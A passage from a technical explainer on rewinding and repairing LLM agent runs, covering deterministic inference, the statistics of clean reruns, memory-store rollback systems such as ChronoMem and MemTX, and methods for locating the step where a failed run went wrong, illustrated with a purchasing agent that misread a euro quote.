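Jones describes three better remedies. The developer can reset the run to a point before the mismatch, which discards model calls the company has paid for. The developer can keep both versions of the logic in the code and have each run follow the one it started with, which becomes hard to maintain after many releases. Temporal can also pin each run to the version of the program it started on, so that only new runs use the new code. Pinning is the simplest for the purchasing agent, which finishes after 180 steps. An agent that never finishes would keep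 its old version running indefinitely, so it has to restart from time to time on the new version with a fresh history.

Temporal is less strict than ActiveGraph about what a request contains, because it compares an activity's type and identifier but not its arguments. If the prompt is an argument, the developer can change "Note" to "Copy" in it during the run without getting an error. Finished calls keep their recorded answers, and later calls use the new prompt. This makes it easy to continue a run after changing the prompt, but the finished run can contain answers to two different prompts, and replay can succeed without any sign of this.

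### Making a model give the same answer twice

Recorded responses don't make new calls repeatable. Since 2025, several groups have worked on making a model server return identical output for identical input, regardless of what other requests it is processing.

Much of this work started with *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. Willison quotes the lab's conclusion that answers vary mainly because the load on the server changes, which changes the number of requests in each batch. Many engineers had blamed parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, but the lab found that this rarely happens in a language model's main computation.

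The lab rewrote the routines that add up numbers so that they use the same order for every batch size. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that the same prompt had produced 80 different answers at temperature 0 with the standard routines, while 1,000 repetitions with the new ones gave identical output. The new routines were slower because a fixed order prevents the chip from using the fastest method for each batch.

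SGLang and vLLM, two widely used open-source programs for running models, have adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported that SGLang's version took 34% longer on average than its normal mode, compared with 62% for the lab's original. SGLang's version also made sampling repeatable above temperature 0 by computing the random choice from a seed sent with each request. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes a similar mode, still in beta, that works on Nvidia, AMD and Intel hardware.

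Later measurements under realistic traffic found much higher costs. These are the main figures from 2026:

| Method | How it works | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM | Always use one slow but consistent routine for each operation | 1.67 to 10.3 times the normal time per token |
| Detent | Uses faster routines, but stops the batch from affecting which one runs | 1.04 to 1.17 times the normal time per token |
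| CoRun | Reads each prompt alone, then pads every batch to the same size | 32.6 ms per step in one test, against 19.4 ms normally and 88.4 ms with batch-invariant routines |
| BlockLock | Keeps the protected request in a slot of fixed size | 0.5 to 0.8% more time than ordinary batching in PyTorch, in its cheaper mode |

The first two rows come from Xin and colleagues, who built Detent. Their highest figures for the existing modes come from overloaded servers. When they gave each system only as much traffic as it could handle, the existing modes still took 2.0 to 2.3 times as long as Detent in the two cases they report. BlockLock's low figure is for a fixed batch size and is measured against a general machine-learning library, so it isn't directly comparable with Detent's.

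Making one request repeatable can also slow down others that don't need to be. Gond and colleagues ran 11 requests together on SGLang and asked for deterministic output on just one. The server's total output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second because the whole batch had to use the slower routines. Their system, LLM-42, generates text at normal speed, recomputes it in a fixed order only for requests that need deterministic output, and rolls back whenever a token differs.

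So repeatable answers no longer have to be very slow, but they require control of the server. A company that runs the purchasing agent on its own machines can switch on one of these modes, while a customer of a hosted model depends on the provider. The guarantees are narrow. Detent's applies only to one installation with one set of settings, and Zhao, Yang and colleagues exclude changes of hardware, number format or software version from theirs. Qi and colleagues found that on one Nvidia chip, a standard routine could make answers vary even when a request ran alone, until they disabled it. To repeat step 60 next year, the operator would have to keep the log, the model, the software and the same type of chip.

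### Why the same answer doesn't predict a different one

Suppose the company now runs the purchasing agent on a deterministic server at temperature 0, and the model gives the dollar sign a score of 24.6 and the euro sign 24.5. The model will write "$9,200" every time, so a thousand runs provide no more information than one, and none of them shows how close it came to writing the euro sign. Changing "Note" to "Copy", or adding a line break, could shift the scores enough to make it write the euro sign instead.

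The reverse case is more dangerous because, if the euro sign is only slightly more probable, the model will pass any number of repeated tests on this quote but may then misread the next supplier's. Deterministic inference makes a result repeatable, which helps a developer find a fault in the harness, but it doesn't make the model more accurate or less sensitive to wording.

Old logs are an unreliable guide to changed runs for a similar reason. Gonuguntla tested whether they could predict what happens when a different model takes over partway through a task. The prediction was the result the new model had got when it did the whole task itself. It was wrong in all five cases that involved a predicted or actual success, missing three successes and predicting two that didn't occur. Five cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the reason for the errors is fairly clear. The new model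 inherited files and a history that it hadn't had in its own run.

### How little one clean rerun shows

A correct rerun does not show that the problem is fixed. If the model misreads the quote one time in ten, an operator who returns to step 59 and reruns the task without repairing anything will still see "€9,200" 90% of the time, and ten reruns will all be correct 35% of the time.

If each independent rerun fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* of them are all clean is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that would give this result only 5% of the time:

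(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>

For ten clean reruns, this gives *p* = 0.26. The agent could still be failing in up to 26% of runs.

| Clean reruns, with no failures | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

For more than about 20 reruns, dividing 3 by the number of reruns gives nearly the same limit.

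The reruns have to be independent. Ten reruns on a deterministic server with the same seed count as one, and so do ten recorded replays. The operator needs to use different seeds or ordinary sampling, with the settings the agent uses in real work. The limit applies only to this quote under these conditions.

Runs still need to be repeated when the temperature is set to 0. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports on 60,000 agent runs, in which 12 setups each attempted the same tasks ten times. Success rates varied between repetitions even at temperature 0, and for one model the typical variation rose from 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points when the temperature went down from 0.6 to 0. Results on individual tasks can vary more than the average. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) found that two runs of the same web agent could have almost the same success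 rate but succeed on different tasks. The operator of the purchasing agent cares about one task, so a steady average is of little use to them.

Fifty-nine full reruns would be expensive, but the operator can learn a lot by repeating only the step that went wrong. Each step adds 500 tokens, so a call at step 60 sends 30,000 tokens, and 242 such calls use as many input tokens as one rerun of steps 60 to 180. If the model reads the euro sign correctly in all 242, the failure rate at that step is probably below about 1.2%. Repeating the test with the old prompt shows whether the edit made the difference or the misreading was always rare. Finding a new mistake at step 61 or later still takes complete reruns.

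## Restoring long-term memory

Rewinding the purchasing agent's conversation to step 59 doesn't remove the false price that the agent saved to its memory store at step 75. The operator has to repair the store separately, and few systems have a way to do this. In a survey of 435 works on agents with persistent state, Ding and colleagues found only 27 with any rollback mechanism.

### Why memory is harder to rewind

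A conversation belongs to one session, but a memory store can serve many sessions at once. Suppose the company's accounts agent shares the store, and by step 180 it contains four new entries:

| Entry | Saved by | Content | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purchasing agent, step 75 | "Supplier A charges $9,200 for this pump" | No |
| 2 | Purchasing agent, step 90 | "The third supplier delivers within three weeks" | Yes |
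| 3 | Purchasing agent, step 130 | "Supplier A is the cheapest source of this pump" | No, because it relies on entry 1 |
| 4 | Accounts agent, around the same time | "Purchases over $10,000 need a second signature" | Yes |

The operator wants to keep entries 2 and 4. Entry 4 didn't come from the purchasing run, so that run's log doesn't show that a restore could remove it. Other sessions may already have read entry 1. If one is still running when the operator repairs the store, it can save the wrong price again.

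The store also contains data computed from its entries. Many agents search memory by meaning. A model turns each entry into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and a search index finds the embeddings closest to that of a question. If a program restores the entries but not the index, a search for pump prices can still lead to entry 1. The program can fix this by recomputing the embeddings from the restored entries. Conclusions and summaries such as entry 3 are harder to repair, because a model has to write them again.

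The operator can return the whole store to an earlier point or change one entry:

| Entry | Return the whole store to step 74 | Remove only entry 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A's wrong price | Gone | Gone |
| 2. Delivery terms | Lost | Kept |
| 3. A is cheapest | Gone | Still there, and still wrong |
| 4. Second signature | Lost | Kept |

Restoring the whole store gives a consistent result but loses two correct facts. The single change keeps those facts but leaves a preference for Supplier A with no price to support it. An operator can also restore the whole store and then add back entries 2 and 4, after checking that neither relies on entry 1.

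### Reverting a single memory

Google's Memory Bank, a hosted memory service, keeps a separate history for each memory. According to Google Cloud's *Memory revisions*, it saves an unchangeable revision whenever an agent or developer creates, changes or deletes a memory. A developer can return that memory to any earlier revision. Google's announcement, *Vertex AI Agent Engine introduced Memory Revisions!*, compares the revisions to Git's commit history.

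Memory Bank can merge new information into an existing memory on the same subject. If the store already had "Supplier A sells laboratory pumps", the misreading might change it to "Supplier A sells laboratory pumps and charges $9,200 for this one". Rolling back that memory would restore the original sentence. But if the service had later added A's delivery time to the same memory, the rollback would remove that too. Each revision created by a merge also records the new information in its original form, so the developer can find the delivery time and add it again.

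If the wrong price began as a new memory, like entry 1, it has no earlier text to restore, so the developer has to correct or delete it. In either case, entry 3 stays as it is. Developers can label revisions with their source, but entries 2 and 3 came from the same session, so a session label wouldn't distinguish the correct one from the wrong one.

By default, Google keeps revisions for 365 days. After someone deletes a memory, its revisions stay available for only 48 hours.

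Anthropic's hosted agents also keep a version history for each memory, but there is no restore command. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* tells developers to fetch the old version and write its text back. Several sessions can share a store, so this could overwrite another session's recent changes. To prevent that, the developer can include a hash of the text they last read with the update, and the service rejects the update if the stored text no longer matches.

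To return a whole store to step 74 this way, the developer would have to repeat the process for every memory that had changed since. Agents that read the store in the meantime could see a mix of old and new entries. Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, and the most recent ones for longer. Versions remain available after the memory itself is deleted, so a developer has more time than with Google to recover from a mistaken deletion.

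### Memory in Git or a branching database

Letta, a company that makes agents with long-term memory, stores each agent's memory in a Git repository. According to Letta's *MemFS*, the memories are text files, and every edit becomes a commit, Git's term for a saved version. Helper agents reorganise the memory in separate copies of its folder, so the main agent can keep working. *Context Repositories*, Letta's announcement of the design, adds that each commit has a message describing the change.

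Git supports both kinds of restore. It can return the whole folder to an earlier commit, or undo one commit and keep the later ones. If the purchasing agent had saved entry 1 in its own commit, undoing that commit would remove the wrong price and keep the delivery terms. It wouldn't remove entry 3, because Git records which lines changed but not which facts the model relied on.

By default, Letta agents find memories through file names and ordinary text search, so there are no embeddings to update after a restore. Developers can add semantic search, but they have to index the folder separately, and the index can then stop matching the files.

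MatrixOrigin's *Memoria* stores memory in a database that can take snapshots and create branches. A branch shares unchanged data with the original, so creating one doesn't require a full copy. While agents continue to use the main version, an operator could remove entries 1 and 3 on a branch, compare the branch with the main version, and merge the repair.

Memoria keeps memories and their search index in the same database, which makes them easier to restore together. It also has a separate command to rebuild the index, so an operator should check that search results match the restored memories. MatrixOrigin's description includes no test results for recovery from a bad memory.

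### How ChronoMem restores a whole store

Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoMem*, add whole-store restoration to Google's Agent Development Kit, whose own rewind function covers only one session. ChronoMem stores an event log and snapshots in SQLite, a small database that runs inside the program. Whenever the agent writes to memory, ChronoMem does the following in one transaction, so that either all of the changes take effect or none do:

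1. It appends the write to the event log.
2. It saves a snapshot of the whole memory, with a short description of what changed.
3. It moves a pointer called HEAD to the new version.

The agent reads only the version that HEAD points to. Saving a full copy after every write makes a restore simple, but storage grows as it does with full snapshots.

Users can ask for an earlier version without knowing its number. If they write "Go back to before you saved Supplier A's price", ChronoMem searches its descriptions of the versions for the one they mean. Each description lists the facts added, changed or removed, and gives a summary, the type of update and its time. Searching these descriptions is faster than searching the snapshots, which contain the whole memory.

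ChronoMem ranks the versions twice, once by the words they share with the request and once by the similarity of their embeddings. It then combines the two ranks into a score:

score = 1/(60 + rank by words) + 1/(60 + rank by meaning)

The constant 60 is a common choice that limits the influence of a single high rank. A version ranked second on both lists scores 0.032, higher than the 0.028 for one ranked first by words but thirtieth by meaning. A separate model, the reranker, can then read the request alongside each of the best candidates and make the final choice.

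The request in this example closely matches the description of the version that added the false price, but the user wants the version before it. If ChronoMem picks the closest match, it restores the error. To avoid this, it has to take the word "before" into account, and the reranker is the part best placed to do that.

After choosing a version, ChronoMem loads the snapshot, replaces the current memory, moves HEAD and removes all later versions, again in one transaction. It then updates any external search index. If that update fails, the memory stays restored, but the index still reflects the abandoned version and a search may return the false price. ChronoMem can safely repeat the update until it succeeds.

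Removing later versions keeps the history linear but makes a mistaken restore hard to reverse, as cutting off a conversation does. The published procedure doesn't delete events from the log, so the later writes may survive there, but the paper describes no command to restore them. An operator should export the latest version before restoring an older one.

### How well ChronoMem works

Su and colleagues tested ChronoMem on LoCoMo, a set of long conversations spread over many sessions, and MemoryAgentBench, which gives an agent information piece by piece. After the agent had taken in everything, they asked it to go back to an earlier point and answer questions as if the later events had never happened.

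ChronoMem was compared with three methods that leave the memory unchanged. One retrieves the stored items most relevant to the question. Another gives the model the whole history and tells it to ignore everything after the chosen point. The third gives the model only the question and the instruction to go back. The ranges below cover three models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. F1 measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the correct one.

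| Method | LoCoMo, F1 | MemoryAgentBench, accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoMem | 31.3–38.5% | 44.6–55.1% |
| Retrieval alone | 19.4–28.9% | 31.0–35.5% |
| Whole history and an instruction | 13.5–20.6% | 14.9–24.7% |
| Instruction alone | 0.9–2.8% | 0.0–1.2% |

ChronoMem scored highest with every model. The instruction alone scored so low that the models may have lacked the information to answer. The version with the whole history is a fairer test of whether a model can ignore later events, and it still scored well below ChronoMem.

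The improvement in summaries was smaller. On LoCoMo, ChronoMem scored 0.17 to 0.25 on a measure of word overlap with a reference summary, compared with 0.14 to 0.21 for retrieval alone. On MemoryAgentBench, it scored 7 to 14%, and the next best method, which used the whole history with an instruction, scored 1 to 8%.

ChronoMem was much less reliable at choosing the version the user meant:

| | LoCoMo | MemoryAgentBench |
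|---|---|---|
| Chose the exact version | 20.5% | 33.4% |
| Had the right version among its top five | 38.9% | 60.2% |
| Chose a version within two steps of the right one | 31.2% | 58.0% |
| Exact version, without the reranker | 12.0% | 24.3% |

The paper's text gives 39.4% instead of 33.4% for exact choices on MemoryAgentBench, and 65.2% instead of 60.2% for the top five. Even at 39.4%, ChronoMem chose the wrong version most of the time.

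Neighbouring versions share most of their facts, so an agent can answer a question correctly from the wrong version. The answer scores are therefore weak evidence that the agent returned to the intended state. Su and colleagues also planned to check whether answers contained facts from later versions, but they give no figures for this.

If ChronoMem chose a version that was off by one, it could restore the purchasing agent's false price, and it would also have deleted the later versions. Showing the user several candidates and asking for confirmation would be safer, although on LoCoMo a list of five would usually omit the right one. If the user can find the version number in the log, giving it directly to ChronoMem is a better option.

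Su and colleagues also report results only for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. A stronger model might be better at ignoring later events, which would reduce ChronoMem's advantage. But it wouldn't help ChronoMem choose the right version, because the model that answers the questions isn't involved in that choice.

The researchers also created the undo requests themselves, using templates built around a known fact and paraphrases of those templates. They excluded dates and session numbers, which real users might provide, and discarded any request that didn't identify a single point in the history. Real requests could therefore be easier or harder to handle. Su and colleagues promise measurements of the system's overhead but don't include them. ChronoMem can't branch or merge, and they didn't test it with many sessions writing at once.

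### Repairing what the agent built on a false memory

Instead of restoring the whole store, the harness can remove the false memory and everything that relies on it. As *MemShift* (2026) notes, researchers described this idea in 1979 as truth maintenance, which withdraws a belief when its justification fails. To apply it to an agent, the harness has to record which memories and tool results the model used when writing each new entry. In the purchasing example, the record would link entry 3 to entry 1, so the harness would remove both and keep entries 2 and 4.

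When a source is deleted, corrected or made obsolete, *MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) withdraws every affected item before rebuilding any, so the agent can't use a wrong one during the repair. In the paper's tests of six existing memory systems, including Mem0 and Zep, 69.8 to 94.3% of the affected items were still available to the agent after such a change. With MEMOREPAIR the figure was 0%, which follows from the design as long as the record of dependencies is complete.

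Rebuilding was less successful. After corrections on ToolBench, a benchmark of tool use, MEMOREPAIR restored 45.1% of the items it considered repairable. Attempting every possible repair raised this only to 48.8%, and MEMOREPAIR did 57% as much repair work as that approach. More than half of the items stayed withdrawn either way, so an agent can lose a lot of useful memory even when the repair works as intended.

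Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, also rerun the steps that a faulty memory affected. They planted faulty memories in 150 shopping, travel and customer-support tasks, told each repair method which memories were faulty, and measured whether GPT-4o then gave the correct answer:

| Repair | Correct answers | Good memories kept |
|---|---|---|
| Clear the whole store | 40.7% | 0% |
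| Delete the memories the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 78.9% |
| Let a model plan the repair | 77.3% | 100% |
| Follow the recorded dependencies | 85.3% | 100% |

Clearing the store is more drastic than returning it to a snapshot, which would keep the older memories. The lead over a model-planned repair also depended on the model. With Qwen3.6-27B, the results were 66.0% against 61.3%, but with Gemini-3.6-Flash the two methods were almost level, at 73.3% and 74.0%.

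With GPT-4o, the failure returned in 26.6% of the repaired cases when a fresh session used the same store, compared with 12.1% after a model-planned repair. Most of these relapses involved outdated memories. Rerunning nearly every step cut the rate to 7.1% but took 24 model calls per case instead of 5.7.

The test provides little evidence about conclusions such as entry 3. The method examined 143 memories derived from other data, found independent support for 141 of them, and withdrew none. It uses a lenient standard, counting a memory as supported if at least one of its sources is unaffected. Entry 3 relies on Supplier A's wrong price and Supplier B's correct quote, so the method would probably keep it.

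The operator also has to find the faulty memories. *memorywire* (2026) reports a test on a store with 30 planted entries, many of them false but plausible. Programs that look for suspicious content scored 0.036 out of 1 when used for recovery, close to the score for doing nothing. Records of where each entry came from were far more useful. The incorrect price "$9,200" looks as plausible as the correct one, so the operator can detect the error only by following the link to the original quote.

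That link also makes it possible to reread the quote instead of repairing a stored copy. *When Evidence Changes* (Chu, 2026) compared these options using medication lists from intensive-care records. After a document was withdrawn or replaced, repairing only the affected memories took 5 to 10 times fewer tokens than rebuilding all of them. But when Chu included the tokens spent creating and using the memories, rereading the current documents took fewer tokens than either method. In one test with a withdrawn document, a model used an average of 1,827 tokens with rereading, 7,375 with local repair and 9,717 with a full rebuild.

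The records in that test were short. When Chu lengthened them to about 10,000 tokens, memory became more efficient than rereading everything after 2 to 14 uses, partly because the models stopped before extracting all the facts. Reading only the relevant documents was still the most efficient method. Both models had about 7 billion parameters, so the exact figures may differ for stronger ones.

A supplier's quote is short and easy to identify, so the purchasing agent's memory store could keep the quote's location instead of the price. Each session that needs the price could then read the original, and a misreading in one session wouldn't pass to the next through a stored price.

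### When other agents keep writing

Suppose the accounts agent reads entry 1 before the operator corrects it, then tries to save "Supplier A charges $9,200" an hour later. A system that always accepts the latest write would bring the error back.

*MemTX* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking each write before other agents can rely on it. Every agent works from a snapshot of the store. If another agent has committed a different value for the same fact since that snapshot, MemTX rejects the late write. It would reject "$9,200" if the operator had already saved "€9,200". Saving a correction is safer than only deleting the wrong price, because a deletion would leave no newer value for this check to find.

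MemTX also rejects new entries based on a retracted memory. When an operator retracts a memory, MemTX withdraws the conclusions derived from it and isolates the affected summaries, index entries and shared copies until a program can rebuild them. Like the other repair methods, it can follow only the dependencies that agents have recorded. If the accounts agent saved "Pump budget: $9,200" without naming its source, MemTX could not connect it with Supplier A's price.

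Li and colleagues tested MemTX on 90 constructed cases and 56 harder ones, using five models that included GPT-5.5. MemTX outperformed all eight comparison methods with four of the models and roughly matched the best one with GPT-5.5. It was the only method with which none of the models took harmful actions. The researchers designed the cases to cover the kinds of failure MemTX is meant to prevent and wrote their own versions of the rival systems, so independent tests could be less favourable.

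These tests cover only the retraction of individual memories. ChronoMem returns a whole shared store to an earlier version, using a lock to keep a write and a restore from happening at the same time. A session that has already read the false price can still save it again after the restore, so the operator should end such sessions first or rewind them too.

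## Finding the last good step

ChronoMem often restored the wrong version of a memory, and choosing the right point in a whole run is no easier. A harness can restore a snapshot without anyone knowing whether the saved state was correct. The purchasing agent's snapshot from step 139 would load normally, even though it already contains the error. *DART* (2026) similarly distinguishes between a restore that the harness can carry out and one that makes sense given what the agent has since committed to.

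### Where the error entered and where it showed

| Step | What happened | What the agent has if it returns to just before this step |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | The agent misread €9,200 as $9,200 | The original quote, still unread |
| 61 | The error first affected a decision, when the agent noted A as the cheapest | The wrong price, in the conversation |
| 180 | A user noticed the euro sign | The wrong price, the note, the memory, the summary and the sent email |

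The last good step is 59, but the operator starts with only the complaint at step 180 and has to work backwards. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this by sorting steps according to their part in a failure. Step 60 would be the origin of the error, and steps 61, 75 and 120 would propagate it. The email at step 140 would be a manifestation, where someone outside the run could see the result. Another label covers actions the agent should have taken but didn't, such as checking the currency. No single step in the log contains this kind of mistake.

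### Returning too early or too late

At 500 new tokens per step, the choice of point has these costs:

| Return to | Input tokens for the rerun | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| The start | 8.15 million | A clean run that repeats 59 good steps |
| Step 40 | 7.74 million | A clean run that repeats 19 good steps |
| Step 59 | 7.26 million | A clean run |
| Step 139 | 3.28 million | Another recommendation of Supplier A |

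Going back 19 steps too far adds about 7% to the bill. A rerun from step 139 costs less, but it will probably fail, and the operator will then have to pay for a second one from an earlier step. In this run, it is better to go back too far when in doubt. That changes if the error enters late. If the agent had misread the quote at step 150, starting over would use more than three times as many tokens as returning to step 149. Repeating good steps also gives the agent new chances to make mistakes in them.

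Yu and colleagues have a model choose the point to return to in two stages. The model first picks a range of checkpoints from before the decision that committed the agent to the wrong course, leaving out those so early that going back the extra steps would make no difference. They also give it a count of how often the agent has already returned to each checkpoint, which it has when it picks one from the range, excluding known dead ends. Planarian also keeps a record of past attempts.

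### Marking good points during the run

A good state is easiest to identify right after a person or a test has checked it. If a user approves the list of quotes at step 55, the harness can append an event that records the approval and what the user reviewed. When the error turns up at step 180, the operator has a known-good point only four steps before the ideal one. The harness can also mark a point when automated tests all pass, for example during a coding agent's run.

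A mark covers only what the check examined. For example, a format check would pass the misread price. The event should therefore name the check, so that an operator looking for a currency error can ignore marks from checks that never compared currencies.

General-purpose checks are weak at finding failures that raise no error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) studied 660 runs of a customer-service agent, 596 of which failed. Many of the failures ended with a polite message handing the customer to a human. A language model that read the transcripts called 99% of the runs failures. Its confidence ranked a failed run above a successful one only 43% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

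A detector that compared the agent model's internal activations with those from successful runs did better, at 79%, but it scored only 62% on failures without any tool error. It also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of a hosted model don't have. If 5% of all runs fail and the alarm is set to go off on 10% of successful runs, three out of four alarms would be false, and about 2% of the runs without an alarm would still be failures. Such a detector can help people decide which runs to review first, but the absence of an alarm isn't enough to treat a point as known-good.

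Once the operator knows what went wrong, a program can check for that specific error by rebuilding the state after each step and finding the first state in which Supplier A's price has a dollar sign. This takes no model calls and identifies step 60. It works because the error left an exact trace, which a bad judgement or a missing action usually doesn't do.

### Asking a model to name the step

A model can also read the log and identify where the run went wrong. Most tests of this use Who&When, a benchmark of 184 failed runs introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The paper defines the decisive error as the earliest step where a correction would have made the run succeed, with later steps free to adjust. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs, about 27 minutes for each, and were unsure of 15 to 30% of their labels.

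GPT-4o found the exact step 14.2% of the time with the best of three methods, which showed it the log one step at a time. Random guessing would have scored 11.6%. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods scored close to zero.

Results have improved a good deal since then. The table gives the share of runs in which each method named the exact step:

| Method | Short runs (up to 10 steps) | Long runs (5 to 130 steps) |
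|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 15–26% | 7–9% |
| *FALAT* (2026), best version | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues, with five models | 39.7–51.6% | 22.4–31.0% |
| Best fixed rule, without reading the run | 16% | 12% |

The last row comes from Naagarajan and Streif. A rule that always names the first step was right in 16% of the short runs, and one that always names the last step was right in 12% of the long runs. Recent methods are clearly more accurate than these rules, but on long runs they still name the wrong step about 70% of the time.

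A better model doesn't reliably help. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, Gemini 3.8 Flash did best on short runs and Kimi K3 on long ones. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) also found no consistent gain from size, and one 1.5-billion-parameter model did worse on the short runs than a version a third as large. How a method organises the log can matter more. On a different benchmark, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) raised accuracy from 2–4% to about 30% by turning each log into a graph of its steps before looking for the error.

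Near misses are common. *DeFA* (2026) tested the one-step-at-a-time method on all 184 runs and found that it identified the exact step in 22 to 27% of them and came within three steps in about 60%. A three-step miss is large in a run of ten, but in a run of 180 it would be close enough to be useful. The direction of the miss also matters. A guess of step 57 means the operator repeats a little work, while a guess of step 63 leaves the wrong price in place. It therefore makes sense to return to a point some way before the step the model names.

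The test closest to the purchasing case, by Jiang and colleagues, uses 50 runs of a telecommunications agent in which a user complained about a mistake. Their method starts from the complaint and collects earlier steps that share its words, numbers or files. A model labels each step's role in the error, such as origin or propagation, and a program links the steps into a graph. The model then proposes repairs, and the program estimates which ones would break the error's path to the complaint, without rerunning anything. The method found at least one true cause in 47% of the runs, but only about a fifth of the steps it named were true causes.

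### Whether the labels mark the right step

Some of the models' wrong answers may be due to bad labels. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and found the labelled step doubtful in 14. In some, the agents had tried several plans, each with its own mistake. In seven, the labelled step contained no clear error. GPT-5 agreed with the label in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the doubtful ones.

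Naagarajan and Streif found a more basic problem in their customer-service runs. They replayed the agent's database changes to look for a step after which the task could no longer succeed, but only 66 of the 596 failures had one. In the rest, the agent stopped too soon, and by convention the label went to the point where it stopped. On three sets of these runs, a rule that always named the last step was right 67 to 96% of the time. A high score on such a benchmark therefore doesn't show whether a method could find step 60.

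Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) measured the agent's chance of success directly, without labels, in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*. They took 47 failed runs of a coding agent, restored each one to many different steps, and let the agent continue from each step 8 to 32 times, for an average of 331 continuations per run. If the agent succeeds 60% of the time from step 20 and 10% of the time from step 21, then most of the loss in its chance of success happened at step 21.

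They then asked GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3 to name the first mistake in each run. Only 7 of 188 answers matched the step where the chance of success fell most. At 66% of the steps the models named, it didn't fall at all. The two GPT-6 models also reported a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs. A human annotator wrongly flagged only one of those ten runs, but the chance of success also didn't fall at 5 of the 10 human-labeled steps that were tested.

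The damage usually came early, at a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 81% of the most damaging steps the agent only read something. It picked up a wrong idea while exploring, but the models more often identified the later edit that put the idea into code as the cause. The misreading at step 60 is also a wrong idea picked up while reading.

Shen and colleagues also calculated how well a program could use the labels to decide when to abandon a run and start again with the remaining steps. The program would raise the success rate on these tasks from 44% to 57% if it used the measured chances of success, but would lower it by 3 to 8 percentage points if it used the models' labels, partly because it would abandon runs that were going well. In 240 real restarts at the measured points, the agent succeeded 39% of the time, compared with an estimated 26% if it had continued.

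However, these measurements show where an unchanged agent lost its chance of success, which can differ from where a repair would help. Suppose the purchasing agent misreads euro quotes 90% of the time. Its chance of success is then already at most 10% before step 60, so the curve can drop by no more than 10 points at step 60, where the error entered. Step 59 would still be the right place to return to, provided the operator also added a note about the currency.

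### Changing a step and running it again

An operator can test a suspected step directly by correcting it and seeing whether the failure goes away. *CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step with a corrected version, reruns everything after it, and scores the step by whether the run then succeeds. For the purchasing agent, the operator would change "$9,200" to "€9,200" in the response at step 60, rerun from there, and see which supplier the agent recommends.

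Ma and colleagues built DoVer, a system that automatically tests which step caused a team of agents to fail. DoVer splits a failed run into attempts, each starting where the agents made a new plan. In each attempt, a model identifies a suspected step and writes a corrected instruction or plan. DoVer restores the checkpoint at that step, applies the correction, and reruns the rest three times. It counts the suspicion as confirmed if at least two of the three reruns succeed.

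| Tasks | Reruns that succeeded | Confirmed | Partly confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research (AssistantBench) | 17.6% | 15.3% | 4.2% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| Mixed questions (GAIA) | 17.6% | 16.2% | 5.1% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| Easier GAIA questions | 27.5% | 34.9% | 12.7% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| School mathematics (GSMPlus) | 49.0% | | | | |

In one refuted case, the model attributed the failure to an agent not finding a file, but the agent had already opened it. Telling the agent to open the file changed nothing. In most of the inconclusive cases, the agents didn't or couldn't follow the new instruction. One agent was told to jump to the bottom of a web page but had no tool for doing so.

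Two other methods, which only criticised the final answer and tried to improve it, rescued none of the 26 failed runs in the second row. That is good evidence for going back to the suspected step. But neither comparison measured how often an unchanged rerun from the same step would have succeeded, so some of the recoveries may be due to luck.

A successful correction also doesn't prove that everything before it was correct. Adding "Supplier A's quote is in euros" at step 100 might lead the agent to recommend B, even though the error occurred 40 steps earlier. The note from step 61 and the memory from step 75 would still be wrong.

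*Causal Agent Replay* has the same model make the decision at a step again, without changing anything else in the step. A rerun from step 30 also gives the agent another chance to read the quote at step 60, so step 30 will seem to affect the outcome even if it had nothing to do with prices. The paper's rule is therefore to choose the latest step at which deciding again still changes the result. After step 60, the wrong price is in the context and new decisions rarely help, so the rule would pick step 60. The rule found the right step in a simulated run of three steps, which is much shorter than a real log of 180 steps.

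All these methods require new model calls. *VERSE* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reduces that expense by replaying recorded actions. The system, which improves the harnesses of coding agents, removes parts of a failed run and keeps the few steps that still produce the same error. In tests, this reduced the median failed run from 129 steps to 8. By comparison, a model that only read the logs named the planted fault or a step next to it 57.3% of the time. Replaying actions suits failures that come from commands and files. It would be less useful for the misread price, because the recorded note at step 61 would still contain "$9,200" even if step 60 were removed.

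Wang and colleagues count a fix as successful only if the task passes twice, to guard against lucky results. Like any clean reruns, two passes are weak evidence that the fix worked if the agent often succeeds without it.

### Binary search over 180 steps

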